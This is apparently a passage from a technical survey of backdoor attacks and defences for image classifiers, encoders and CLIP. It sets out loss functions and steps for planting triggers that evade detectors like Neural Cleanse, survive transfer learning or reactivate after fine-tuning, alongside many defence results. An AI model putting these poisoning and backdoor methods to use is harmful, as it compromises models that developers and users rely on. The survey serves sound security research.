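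The type of network probably explains much of the disagreement. Each convolutional filter produces its own map of where a pattern occurs, so one filter can naturally specialise in a trigger. In a transformer's running total, a feature can be spread over many numbers, and there is no particular reason for it to line up with any one of them. Training may matter too. Zhu and colleagues found that images with a patch formed a fairly separate group in a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, but were mixed in with clean images in one trained from scratch. One could compare the two types of network directly by calculating the backdoor direction in each and counting how many neurons account for most of its length.

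## Which defences work, and how did later triggers respond?

A developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, so every defence assumes something about the trigger, the poisoned images or the backdoored network. Several well-known defences work when their assumption holds, and later attackers designed triggers that violate it.

### The trigger is small

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) assumes that the trigger covers little of the image. Getting an ordinary model to classify pictures of every other class as, say, trucks takes a large change to the pictures. If a model has a backdoor with "truck" as the target label, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

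The defence takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that moves clean images to that label. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

This is the blending rule with a separate blend ratio for each pixel. For label t, the search minimises

L(f(x′), t) + λ Σ m

The first term penalises images that don't get the label t, the second penalises a large mask, and λ sets the balance between them. The defence then takes the mask sizes for all the labels and divides each size's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of those distances. It flags a label if the result is above 2 and the mask is smaller than the median. Suppose the median size is 100, the median distance is 15, and the mask for "truck" has a size of 20. The result for "truck" is 80/(1.4826 × 15), or about 3.6,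 so the defence flags it.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. However, in a face model with 1,283 labels, the search also flagged 23 that had no backdoor. To remove a backdoor, they added the recovered trigger to some clean training images, kept the correct labels and trained the model on them for one pass. The original trigger's success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and clean accuracy fell by no more than 3.6 points.

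The method misses large triggers. On 32-by-32-pixel traffic-sign images, it stopped detecting white squares larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was higher for the face model, at 39% of the image, because ordinary labels there needed larger changes. The method also failed on traffic signs when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors, because a small mask was then no longer unusual.

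The mask formula also gives a size for a blended trigger. A cartoon blended at 0.2 into a 32-by-32-pixel image has a mask size of 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205. The largest patch the method could detect on traffic signs, a 14-by-14 square, has a size of 196. The cartoon is therefore near the detection limit, though the search might find a smaller substitute for it.

Later triggers were less like small patches. Refool adds imitation reflections that can spread over much of the image. WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, warps the image slightly. Because its trigger is a movement of pixels, no fixed pattern and mask can describe it. Abbasi and colleagues report that many automated detectors have trouble with WaNet.

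### One pattern works on every image

Neural Cleanse also assumes that a single pattern activates the backdoor on any image. Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack, from 2020, avoids this by using a generator network to make a different trigger for each image. ISSBA, a 2021 attack by Yuezun Li and colleagues (called SSBA in the experiments on backdoor directions), hides a short string in each image as faint noise that varies with the image. Neither attack leaves much of a shared pattern for Neural Cleanse to find.

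Triggers whose pixels differ from image to image may still cause a common shift in the network's activations. Karayalçin and colleagues, for example, disabled the ISSBA backdoor on TinyImageNet by removing a single direction from the weights. The input-aware backdoor seems harder to remove. Abad and colleagues retrained backdoored models on triggered images with correct labels, which suppressed the original patch, blended and warped triggers but did not fully remove the input-aware backdoor.

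An attacker can also limit the backdoor to one source class, so that the trigger causes the classifier to misclassify stop signs as speed limits but doesn't affect other signs. Wang and colleagues propose searching for a trigger for every pair of source and target labels. With 43 traffic sign classes, this takes 1,806 searches instead of 43, and they tested it on only one pair of digits.

### Poisoned images stand apart

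A developer with access to the training set can search it for poisoned images. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) assumes that these images form a separate group in the network's features, even if their pixels look ordinary. Training tends to amplify the trigger in those features because the trigger predicts the label so well.

Their defence first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label it collects the features R(x) of all the images, subtracts their average R̄ and finds the direction v along which they vary most. Each image then gets the score

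τ = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

If the poisoned images are far enough from the clean ones, the gap between the two groups is the main source of variation, so v points roughly from one group to the other and the poisoned images score highest. The defence removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

Tran and colleagues proved that this can work if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the images with that label and σ² is a limit on how much either group varies in any direction. With σ = 1, the averages must be about 7.7 apart to meet this condition if 10% of the images are poisoned, and about 24.5 apart if 1% are. The defence may still work with a smaller gap, but a small number of poisoned images is harder to find.

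On CIFAR-10, with small shapes as triggers and 250 or more mislabelled images, the defence often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was within one point of a clean model's. The developer has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every class. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, to remove at most 250 poisoned ones.

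Activation clustering, which Bryant Chen and colleagues published in 2018, relies on a similar assumption. It sorts the final-layer activations for each label into two clusters and treats the smaller one as poisoned.

The hidden-trigger attack was an early problem for this approach because its poisoned images have correct labels and don't contain the trigger. Saha and colleagues applied Spectral Signatures to the class they knew was poisoned and set it to flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case. Their plots showed little separation between the poisoned images and the rest of the class.

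Qi and colleagues (2023) designed attacks to avoid separating poisoned images from clean ones, as *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) describes. Poisoned images therefore don't always form a group of their own, even when the backdoor works.

The separation can fail even for simple triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues poisoned 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 training set with a BadNets-style attack, after which the network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. Activation clustering left this figure almost unchanged at 19.7%, and Spectral Signatures raised it only to 31.0%. The Spectral Signatures result is hard to reconcile with the original one from Tran and colleagues, but they took each set of poisoned images from a single class, such as planes labelled as birds, which may have given the defence a clearer group to find. Correct labels don't always defeat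 this kind of defence. When Khaddaj and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against the label-consistent attack, it raised accuracy on triggered images from 75.6% to 85.4%.

### The backdoor sits in idle neurons

Fine-Pruning needs clean images but no access to the poisoned training set. Liu and colleagues assumed that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on clean images. They removed the least active neurons, then briefly retrained the network on clean data to restore lost accuracy and weaken any remaining backdoor.

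Fine-Pruning eliminated most backdoors that had a single target label. It was less successful against a traffic-sign attack that succeeded if the network gave any wrong label, reducing the success rate from 99% to 29%. Liu and colleagues also built a counter-attack that makes the backdoor share neurons with ordinary classification instead of using idle ones. Pruning alone would then damage the classifier too, but pruning and retraining together still cut the success rate on traffic signs from 90% to 37%. Retraining alone worked as well as the combination against this counter-attack.

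Wang and colleagues tried to disable backdoors by pruning the neurons that responded most to a recovered trigger. The most responsive 1% were enough to activate the backdoor, but other neurons could also activate it, so in a traffic-sign model the researchers had to prune nearly 30% of the layer to disable it. This reduced clean accuracy by about five points. Pruning an earlier layer worked better, but a developer would have to try several layers to find the right one.

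### Is a trigger different from any other feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. A trigger is a feature that predicts a label, just as a cat's ears predict the label "cat". A defender therefore cannot tell which predictive features an attacker added without assuming something about the images or the attack.

They demonstrated this with a natural-looking trigger, pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to another picture then pushed the model towards predicting "cat". A detector that flagged these pictures would also have to flag a genuine dataset in which many cats wore hats. They also found that, even without poisoning, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

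Detection is still possible under this argument, but its reliability depends on the defence's assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They tie this assumption to the attack's success, because if another feature were stronger, an attacker could use it as a better trigger.

To define strength, let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature, when exactly k training images have that feature. The output here is the margin by which the labelled class beats its rivals, and the model hasn't trained on the images being tested. The strength is

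s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Adding one picture of a rare dog breed to the training set can greatly improve recognition of that breed, whereas adding one more picture containing grass changes little.

Measuring every possible feature this way is impossible, so they estimated how much each training image affects the output for every other image. They trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10 in most experiments, and fitted a linear formula that predicts a network's output from the images it was trained on. Poisoned images should strongly support one another, so the defence searches for groups that do and removes the images that appear in them most often.

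In eight experiments with BadNets-style and label-consistent attacks, the retrained networks classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly, and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. An earlier defence, which assumes that poisoned images don't help the model classify clean ones, did about as well or better in six of the eight experiments. Training 100,000 networks is also impractical for most developers, so these results mainly support the assumption behind the procedure rather than the procedure itself.

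The assumption failed at first in an experiment where 5% of the training set was poisoned. The models were trained on random subsets of 50% of the data, and half of the poisoned images were enough to establish the backdoor fully. Adding one more therefore made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on subsets of 30% solved the problem. An attack can thus be too strong for this measurement to detect, unless the defender tries smaller subsets.

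### Backdoors that nobody planted, and backdoors nobody can find

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports more cases like the tennis ball. The team searched 56 downloaded models, most of them image classifiers, for changes to the input that work like known triggers, and found 315, with at least one in every model. For example, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet classifier give the same wrong answer for 93.82% of 50,000 test images. Existing scanners found at most 65 of these natural backdoors.

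Such patterns resemble universal adversarial perturbations, and the number found depends on how much the image is allowed to change. They make a scanner's result harder to interpret. If Neural Cleanse finds a small trigger, the model is vulnerable, but someone may not have attacked it. The user may not care about the difference, because an attacker can exploit either kind of backdoor. Tao and colleagues traced most natural backdoors to the make-up of the dataset, and could remove the ones they studied with further training that lowered accuracy by less than two points.

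Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a planted backdoor that no practical test can find. In their proofs, the attacker trains the model for someone else, as in outsourced training, and keeps a secret key.

Their first construction works for any model and uses digital signatures, codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether its input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. A user who can only send inputs to the model can't feasibly find one that it answers differently from the version without the backdoor. A user who inspects the model's internals might still find the signature check.

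The second construction stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. Telling the result apart from an honestly trained model would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any efficient algorithm. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model built on random features, one of them a network with a single hidden layer. It doesn't cover ordinary deep networks or an attacker who can only poison data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

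The result rules out a general detector for models from an untrusted trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways to reduce the risk without detecting the backdoor. One is to make the trainer prove that it followed the training procedure with random numbers the customer supplied. Another is to add noise to each input before classifying it, which can disrupt a trigger if the defender knows a limit on its size.

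### Removing the trigger but not the backdoor

Most tests of a repaired model measure only whether the original trigger still works. In March 2026 Abad and colleagues argued that this isn't enough, because a network compresses many different images into similar internal features. Other changes to the pixels may therefore produce the same features as the trigger did.

They repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 models with two existing defences. BAN retrains the model while disturbing its neurons, and NAD retrains it to match the internal attention maps of a clean teacher network. They then searched the repaired models for substitute triggers, again steering the search along the backdoor direction. The success rates, in per cent, were:

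| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Substitutes after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Substitutes after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blended | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| Warp | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-aware | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

The defences had reduced the success rate of most of the original triggers to about chance, but the substitute triggers still worked on most images. The substitutes are harder to use than an ordinary trigger because the attacker has to compute a new one for each image.

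It is less clear how much of this success comes from the backdoor, because targeted adversarial examples often work on undefended models that never had one. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers failed on clean models, but they don't report running the guided search on a clean model, which would settle the question. Their definition of the backdoor region doesn't settle it either, because it includes every internal state that the last layer assigns to the target label, including those produced by genuine members of the class.

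Steering the search along the backdoor direction gives some evidence of a link, but an unsteered search did at least as well on all twelve unrepaired ResNet-18 models when both could change pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255. On the CIFAR-10 patch model, the unsteered search succeeded 99.89% of the time and the steered search 99.78%. The experiment gives a good reason not to treat a failed trigger as proof of a complete repair, but it doesn't establish that what remains is the old backdoor.

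Neural Cleanse had already found a related result by accident. In two face models with triggers designed to excite particular neurons, the triggers it recovered were 6 to 11 times smaller than the originals and in different places, yet they activated the same backdoors.

### A decoy for the backdoor

Some recent defences try to keep the backdoor out of the model during training. Zhu and colleagues used a small side branch as a decoy, because such a branch tends to learn triggers first. The developer trains it alongside the main network and then discards it, hoping to remove the backdoor too.

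Choosing how much each branch should contribute to the answer during training is difficult. When both had a fixed weight of 0.5, the main network learned no patch backdoor, but its clean accuracy was only 82.22% because the side branch had learned some of the ordinary content. With weights of 0.9 for the main network and 0.1 for the side branch, clean accuracy rose to 88.71%, but the attack success rate rose to 92.28%.

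Zhu and colleagues therefore set the weights separately for each image:

w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_side)

E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, which is low for confident predictions and high for uncertain ones. If the main network's entropy is 1.5 and the side branch's is 0.5, the main network gets a weight of 0.75, so it can still learn ordinary images that the side branch has already learned. Extra loss terms push the two branches towards different features and predictions, to discourage the main network from copying the side branch's response to the trigger.

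Adding those extra terms cut the average success rate of five attacks on CIFAR-10 from 90.79% to 0.48%. The warp was one of the hardest triggers to trap. It succeeded about 84% of the time when the defence left out either of the two terms that use what the branches learned in the previous pass.

### Starting from a few known examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, make a different assumption, that an investigator has already confirmed a few poisoned images. Their default set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 images, two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset measures how similar every other training image is to these 22. The estimated chance that image i is poisoned is

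p_i = Σ w_ij g_j / Σ w_ij

Here g_j is 1 if verified image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and the weight w_ij grows with the similarity between images i and j. If one poisoned image has a weight of 6 and two clean ones each have a weight of 2, the estimate is 0.6. The method removes every image with an estimate of at least 0.5. It doesn't train on the 22 images, so it can't overfit them.

Han and colleagues tested it on attacks with correct labels, which poisoned 10% of the target class. Three of the attacks used a patch, a blended picture and Barni's wave, and chose the target-class images on which the trigger would have most effect. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

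| Trigger | No defence | Activation clustering | Cleaning from verified examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 13.1 |
| Patch on selected images | 89.7 | 89.2 | 27.2 |
| Blended picture on selected images | 93.8 | 93.8 | 46.2 |
| Wave on selected images | 93.7 | 93.8 | 34.0 |

Activation clustering worked well on Narcissus but hardly at all on the other three attacks. Cleaning from verified examples reduced the success rates of all four and left clean accuracy at about 93–95%, but the blended attack still worked almost half the time. FLARE, Hou and colleagues' method that examines every layer, cut the success rates to 5–10%, but it discarded so much of the data that clean accuracy fell to 46–55%.

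Finding the first two poisoned images may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a test in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisoned images that had slight changes and correct labels. The method is better suited to cleaning up after an incident, when investigators already have some examples, than to checking a new dataset.

### How well do the results carry over?

Zhu and colleagues compared eleven defences, including their own, against ten attacks on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for six of them as percentages. PIPD gradually isolates suspicious training images, PDB has the developer plant a defensive backdoor, and ESTI, from 2025, uses a small trusted sample to sort the training data.

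| Defence | Trusted clean data needed | Patch success | Blended success | Average success, ten attacks | Clean accuracy when nothing is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 99.93 | 98.63 | 93.21 | 91.19 |
| Fine-Pruning | 5 | 5.63 | 6.99 | 20.81 | 86.44 |
| NAD | 5 | 1.93 | 5.48 | 14.15 | 87.34 |
| PIPD | None | 0.64 | 2.69 | 3.44 | 85.92 |
| PDB | 10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 1.16 | 82.60 |
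| ESTI | 1 | 0.00 | 64.54 | 7.95 | 82.22 |
| Decoy branch | None | 0.00 | 0.01 | Below 1.16 | 90.37 |

All eleven defences cut the patch's success rate below 6%, so testing against a patch is little help in identifying the best one. ESTI stopped the patch completely, but the blended trigger still succeeded almost two-thirds of the time. Against Fine-Pruning, the other eight attacks had an average success rate of about 24%, roughly four times the patch's rate. A defence tested only on a white-square patch may therefore fail against a trigger that was already well known in 2017.

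The decoy branch has worked in tests against the widest range of trigger families. It brought the attack success rate near or below 1% whether the poisoned images had wrong or correct labels, including for warps, input-aware triggers and Barni's wave. Zhu and colleagues also report that it worked on traffic signs with a ResNet-18, and in tests with VGG-16 and vision transformers. But its inventors ran these tests themselves, and they didn't test it against attackers who control the training process.

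Evidence for the other methods is narrower. Tran and colleagues got similar results on ResNet and VGG networks, but they used small triggers and wrong labels. Khaddaj and colleagues tested the strongest-feature method on one small network and one dataset. Han and colleagues also used one small network and one dataset in their backdoor tests.

The last column of the table, which covers clean datasets, matters to any developer who doesn't know whether the data are poisoned. Most of these defences reduced accuracy there by about four to nine points. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which makes the network unlearn the images it fitted fastest, reduced accuracy from 91.19% to 70.35%, because even a clean dataset has some images that a network learns quickly. The decoy branch lowered accuracy by less than one point.

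## Does a backdoor survive when a model is adapted to a new task?

In transfer learning, developers adapt a downloaded model by replacing its last layer with one that has an output for each of their own classes, then training on their own images. They often freeze the early layers, leaving those weights unchanged, because features such as edges and shapes are useful in almost any task. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) notes that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer.

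The new last layer may have no output for the attacker's original target label. But any neurons in the frozen layers that respond to the trigger still do so. The new layer gives class k the score

s_k = Σ w_kj a_j + b_k

where a_j is the activation of frozen neuron j, w_kj is its weight for class k, and b_k is a constant. Each training image changes w_kj by an amount proportional to a_j. If neuron j responds only to the trigger, a_j is zero on every clean image, so w_kj stays at its random starting value. Suppose that value is 0.3 for one class and −0.2 for another, and the trigger raises a_j from 0 to 5. The first class gains 1.5 points and the second loses 1, which may be enough to change the answer. But clean training doesn't tie the change to any particular label, so an ordinary backdoor should cause errors that the attacker can't control.

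### From American to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested this with a backdoored detector of American traffic signs, apparently the one they had trained to give random wrong answers. They kept its convolutional layers, increased the number of outputs from three to five, and retrained the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. For comparison, they did the same with an American-sign detector that had no backdoor.

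They also tried to strengthen the backdoor before the transfer, by multiplying the input weights of the three groups of neurons that responded to the sticker by a factor of up to 100. The accuracy of the resulting Swedish detectors, in per cent, was:

| Swedish detector | Clean signs | Signs with the sticker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
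| Backdoored, strengthened 10 times | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 50 times | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

When the backdoor was not strengthened, the sticker lowered the backdoored detector's accuracy by 13.3 points and the clean detector's by 2.5, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points. The effect varied by class. On mandatory signs, the backdoored detector lost 22.3 points and the clean one 4.8. On warning signs, the losses were 22.6 and 17.3, so most of that drop was not due to the backdoor.

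The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger figure, a 25% drop in accuracy. This comes from the detector strengthened by a factor of 20, whose accuracy on stickered signs is 45.1%, 25.1 points below the honest detector's 70.2%. Without strengthening, the gap is only 8.6 points. Gu and colleagues report that strengthening lowers clean accuracy by 3%, but in their own figures the drop is 4.4 points from the honest detector and 6.6 from the unstrengthened one. The strengthened neurons must have been somewhat active on clean signs, because multiplying zero by 20 would have changed nothing. Beyond a factor of 50, strengthening lowered accuracy on clean signs almost as much as on stickered ones.

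In all these tests, the attack succeeded if it lowered accuracy, and Gu and colleagues didn't make the Swedish detector give an answer of their choice. Even with the strongest version, the detector classified 30.8% of stickered signs correctly, compared with only 1.3% for the American random-target detector. Retraining seems to have erased what the later layers had learned about avoiding the right answer, but left a disturbance that those layers weren't trained to handle.

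An attacker would also need people to download the model. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular repository, which listed 39 models on a wiki that an attacker could edit. Twenty-two entries had no checksum, a code for verifying that a file is the original. One well-known model's checksum didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

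### Honest layers and a poisoned last layer

Chen and colleagues tested the opposite case by training only the last layer of VGG-Face on poisoned images. They thought its 37 frozen layers, already trained on 2.6 million photographs of celebrities, might act as a defence because the attacker can't affect them.

The table compares VGG-Face with DeepID, which they trained from scratch. The blend ratios for each trigger were the same in both networks.

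| Trigger | DeepID, all layers trained | VGG-Face, last layer trained |
|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty, blended at 0.05 in training and 0.2 at test | 95.70% with 230 images | 92.70% with 1,154 images |
| Noise, blended at 0.2 in training and 0.5 at test | 97.43% with 115 images | 99.86% with 11 images |
| Solid purple sunglasses | About 90% with 57 images | 93.13% with 230 images |
| Purple sunglasses, blended at 0.2 in training and solid at test | Above 90% with 57 images | 95.12% with 1,154 images |

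Freezing the clean layers meant the attacker needed about five times as much effort with the cartoon trigger, but only about a tenth as much with the noise trigger. The noise trigger was stronger than the cartoon in both networks, so its strength can't explain why freezing had opposite effects on the two.

A likely explanation is that the last layer can only combine features that the frozen layers already compute. Training to tell faces apart may have made VGG-Face's features insensitive to a faint cartoon, leaving the last layer little with which to detect it. Noise over the whole picture probably shifts many features in a similar way on every face, so a few examples are enough to link that shift to a name. Training DeepID could produce new filters for either pattern. But the networks also differ in depth and image size, and Chen and colleagues didn't examine the features directly.

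The frozen layers did not protect the model against some physical triggers. With one volunteer's reading glasses as the trigger, 20 poisoned images produced a 100% attack success rate on VGG-Face, while 200 were too few on DeepID.

Unpoisoned features can also support a backdoor in newer models. In one experiment in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on, using 16 images per ImageNet class. A patch attack on the add-on succeeded 99.79% of the time.

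### Backdoors designed to be inherited

An attacker who publishes a model can regain control over its answer by planning for the new task. Yao and colleagues called this a latent backdoor. Suppose the attacker expects a company to adapt a celebrity-recognition model to its own staff, and he wants to impersonate one employee. The published model has no label for her, so he ties the trigger to the model's internal features for her face instead.

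He temporarily retrains the model to recognise her, using some photographs of her and of other people. He then searches for a trigger pattern that gives any picture features like hers at a chosen layer K, and adjusts the weights to minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λD(F_K(T(x)), φ)

ℓ is the ordinary training loss for an image x with label y, F is the model, and T adds the trigger. F_K gives the features at layer K, φ is the average of those features over the employee's photographs, D measures the difference between the two, and λ sets the balance between ℓ and D. Finally, the attacker restores the original last layer, which removes the employee's label, and publishes the model with advice to freeze at least the first K layers.

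When the company adds her as a class and follows the advice, the later layers receive nearly the same features from a stranger's image containing the trigger as from an image of her. If those layers learn to recognise her, they will also classify the stranger as her.

Yao and colleagues used triggers covering 4% of the picture and at most 50 images of the target. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of images for digits and on 100% for traffic signs, faces and irises. Clean accuracy was about the same as with a backdoor-free starting model in three of the four tasks, but fell from 97.4% to 91.8% for faces. With a single image of the target, average success ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The team also made a traffic-sign model using about ten phone photographs of American stop signs, and its backdoor worked every time after the transfer.

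Later developers increasingly started from encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features without assigning it a class. Self-supervised learning trains an encoder without class labels, for example by making it give similar features to two crops of the same picture. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, showed how to plant a backdoor in a finished encoder f using unlabelled pictures and one reference photograph r of the target class. Their attack trains a new encoder f′ to minimise the average of

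−s(f′(T(x)), f′(r)) − λ₁s(f′(r), f(r)) − λ₂s(f′(x), f(x))

where s is the similarity between two lists of features. The first term makes triggered pictures resemble the reference photograph. The others keep the features of the reference photograph and of clean pictures close to what they were. All three turned out to be necessary. Without the middle term, for instance, success in one test fell from 99.73% to 59.15%.

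BadEncoder froze a backdoored encoder and trained a small classifier on its features with clean data. The attack's success rate ranged from 95.04% to 99.73% across six combinations of datasets, and was at least 98.9% with backdoored versions of encoders released by Google and OpenAI. The triggers were fairly large, covering about 10% of the small images and 5% of the large ones.

The attack's success depended heavily on the reference photograph. With one photograph of a truck it worked 99.73% of the time, but with two others it worked 11.64% and 0.23% of the time, because the new classifier didn't recognise those two as trucks. With all three it worked 99.24% of the time, so the attacker doesn't need to know in advance which photograph the classifier will recognise.

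### Image-text models trained on web data

An honest publisher can still release an encoder with a backdoor. CLIP's developers collect its captioned training pictures from the web, where an attacker can post pictures too. In June 2021, Carlini and Terzis, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, put a small patch on some of the pictures in a set of 3 million and gave them captions that mentioned the target class.

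CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so it could fit the false pairs by changing either one. The attacker needs the image encoder to change, so Carlini and Terzis used many different captions. They reasoned that training would more easily change the features of one patch than those of every caption.

With 300 poisoned pictures, or 0.01% of the set, the backdoor worked about half the time in zero-shot use, where CLIP picks the class whose description best matches the picture. Zero-shot use doesn't require training a classifier, so no clean retraining disturbs the backdoor. When Carlini and Terzis trained a new last layer on labelled ImageNet pictures, the resulting classifier sometimes resisted a backdoor that worked in zero-shot use. They left the reason open, but perhaps the new layer gave little weight to the features that the patch changed.

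More clean data did little to weaken the backdoor when there were enough poisoned pictures. To measure the backdoor's strength with little computation, Carlini and Terzis calculated how similar the encoder's features were for different pictures with the same patch. With 300 poisoned pictures, the effect was almost constant as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the set exceeded a million. Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model was also nearly constant, though here larger training sets seemed to raise the minimum number of poisoned pictures. Larger encoders were easier to attack. One with a million parameters never learned the backdoor, while one with 30 million always did.

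### What training on clean data removes

A frozen layer keeps its response to a trigger, but retraining more layers can remove the backdoor. Yao and colleagues planted a latent backdoor at the 14th of 16 layers, and its success rate fell to 0% when the user retrained any earlier layer. Accuracy on clean images also fell as the user retrained more layers, which limits this defense because people use transfer learning when they have few images.

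Retraining doesn't work equally well against every trigger. Lee and colleagues took backdoored ImageNet models and fine-tuned them, continuing their training on a clean sample of 1% of the data. They also tried knowledge distillation, which trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Developers often use it to make a smaller copy of a model, and the student learned only from clean images. The attack success rates for a ResNet-50 and a smaller ResNet-18 student, in per cent, were:

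| Trigger | Original model | After fine-tuning | Student after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.11 | 0.7 | 0.11 |
| Blended picture | 99.89 | 99.9 | 0.10 |
| Reflection | 97.73 | 92.3 | 0.80 |
| Warp | 99.98 | 0.0 | 0.09 |
| Natural corner pattern | 99.95 | 35.2 | 96.23 |
| Natural low-frequency pattern | 100 | 99.8 | 96.65 |

Fine-tuning removed the patch and warp backdoors but left the blended one intact. Removing the patch backdoor also lowered accuracy on clean images from 76.5% to 52.5%. Distillation removed the backdoors for all four ordinary triggers. The student starts with new weights, and the original model's outputs on clean images give it no information about triggers absent from those images.

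The last two rows are an attack that Lee and colleagues designed to get around this. Instead of adding a pattern to training images, they searched for one that was already common there. For the corner pattern, they compared the four-by-four-pixel patches in the bottom right corners of 10,000 images and looked for a patch p that many others resembled. They gave the target label to every training image that satisfied

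d(φ(x), p) < t

where φ(x) is the corner of image x, d is the distance between two corners, and the threshold t let through about 5% of images. At test time they pasted p into the corner of any picture. The low-frequency version did the same with the broad variations of brightness and colour across the image.

Clean images that happen to contain the pattern now get the target label from the original model, and the student copies that label. Lee and colleagues also looked at the channels (groups of neurons that share a filter) most responsible for each backdoor. When they ranked channels by how much they contributed on clean images, the main channels for the warp were at the 0.6th percentile, while those for the natural corner pattern were at the 79th. A trigger detector that is inactive on clean images can therefore survive in frozen layers, but a student can't learn it by copying the original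 model's answers on those images.

Mislabelling 5% of ImageNet for this attack means changing more than 50,000 labels, and clean accuracy fell from 76.74% to 73.12% with the corner pattern. Fine-tuning reduced the low-frequency backdoor's success rate to 3.0% in a ResNet-18, though clean accuracy also fell, to 54.7%. When Lee and colleagues removed the target class from the data used for distillation, the success rate dropped to zero. They attribute this to the loss of images with the pattern, but a student model trained without examples of a class may not learn to predict that class at all.

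### A backdoor that fine-tuning switches on

*Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, November 2026) describes a backdoor that is inactive in the published encoder and activates after the user fine-tunes every layer on clean data. The attacker needs a small set of images from the kind of task the user will probably have, but none of the user's own images.

He first fine-tunes several copies of the encoder on his images, to imitate what the user might do. He then searches for a faint trigger that produces the target label in these copies but not in the original encoder. Next, he trains the encoder on the new task and the backdoor together. Finally, he hides the backdoor by training on triggered images with the penalty

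max(0, 2 + z_t − z_o)

where z_t is the target label's score and z_o is the highest score of any other label. If the scores are 7 and 4, the penalty is 5. It reaches zero when the target label is at least 2 points behind, so training suppresses the wrong answer without necessarily erasing the features that led to it. The user's fine-tuning then brings the answer back.

Jin and colleagues found that teaching the encoder the ordinary task along with the backdoor was critical. This may be because an encoder that already handles the task needs to change less during fine-tuning, so more of the backdoor survives. Their results with CLIP fit this explanation. CLIP was harder to attack than a ResNet-50, and they suggest this is because fine-tuning changes its features more.

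The highest success rate was 97%. In a harder test, the attacker prepared a ResNet-50 with one collection of satellite images and the user fine-tuned it on another. Jin and colleagues counted only images that did not belong to the target label and that the model had not already assigned to it. The attack succeeded on 87.46% of these images, compared with 17.93% for the best earlier attack and 0.14% for the latent backdoor.

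The advantage was much smaller on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The new attack succeeded 71.81% of the time there and the best earlier one 63.26%, with wide margins of error. The choice of measure also mattered because there were only two classes. The latent backdoor appeared to succeed 57.02% of the time when the count included images that already had the target label, but 1.89% by the strict measure.

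Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six of them failed to remove the backdoor reliably, made the model much less useful, or stopped working after further clean fine-tuning. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, detected the backdoor and repaired the model, but it works only on CLIP models. The attacker has to guess the user's task and target class well enough to collect suitable images, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor carries over to unrelated tasks.

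## How well do these attacks work on specialised classifiers?

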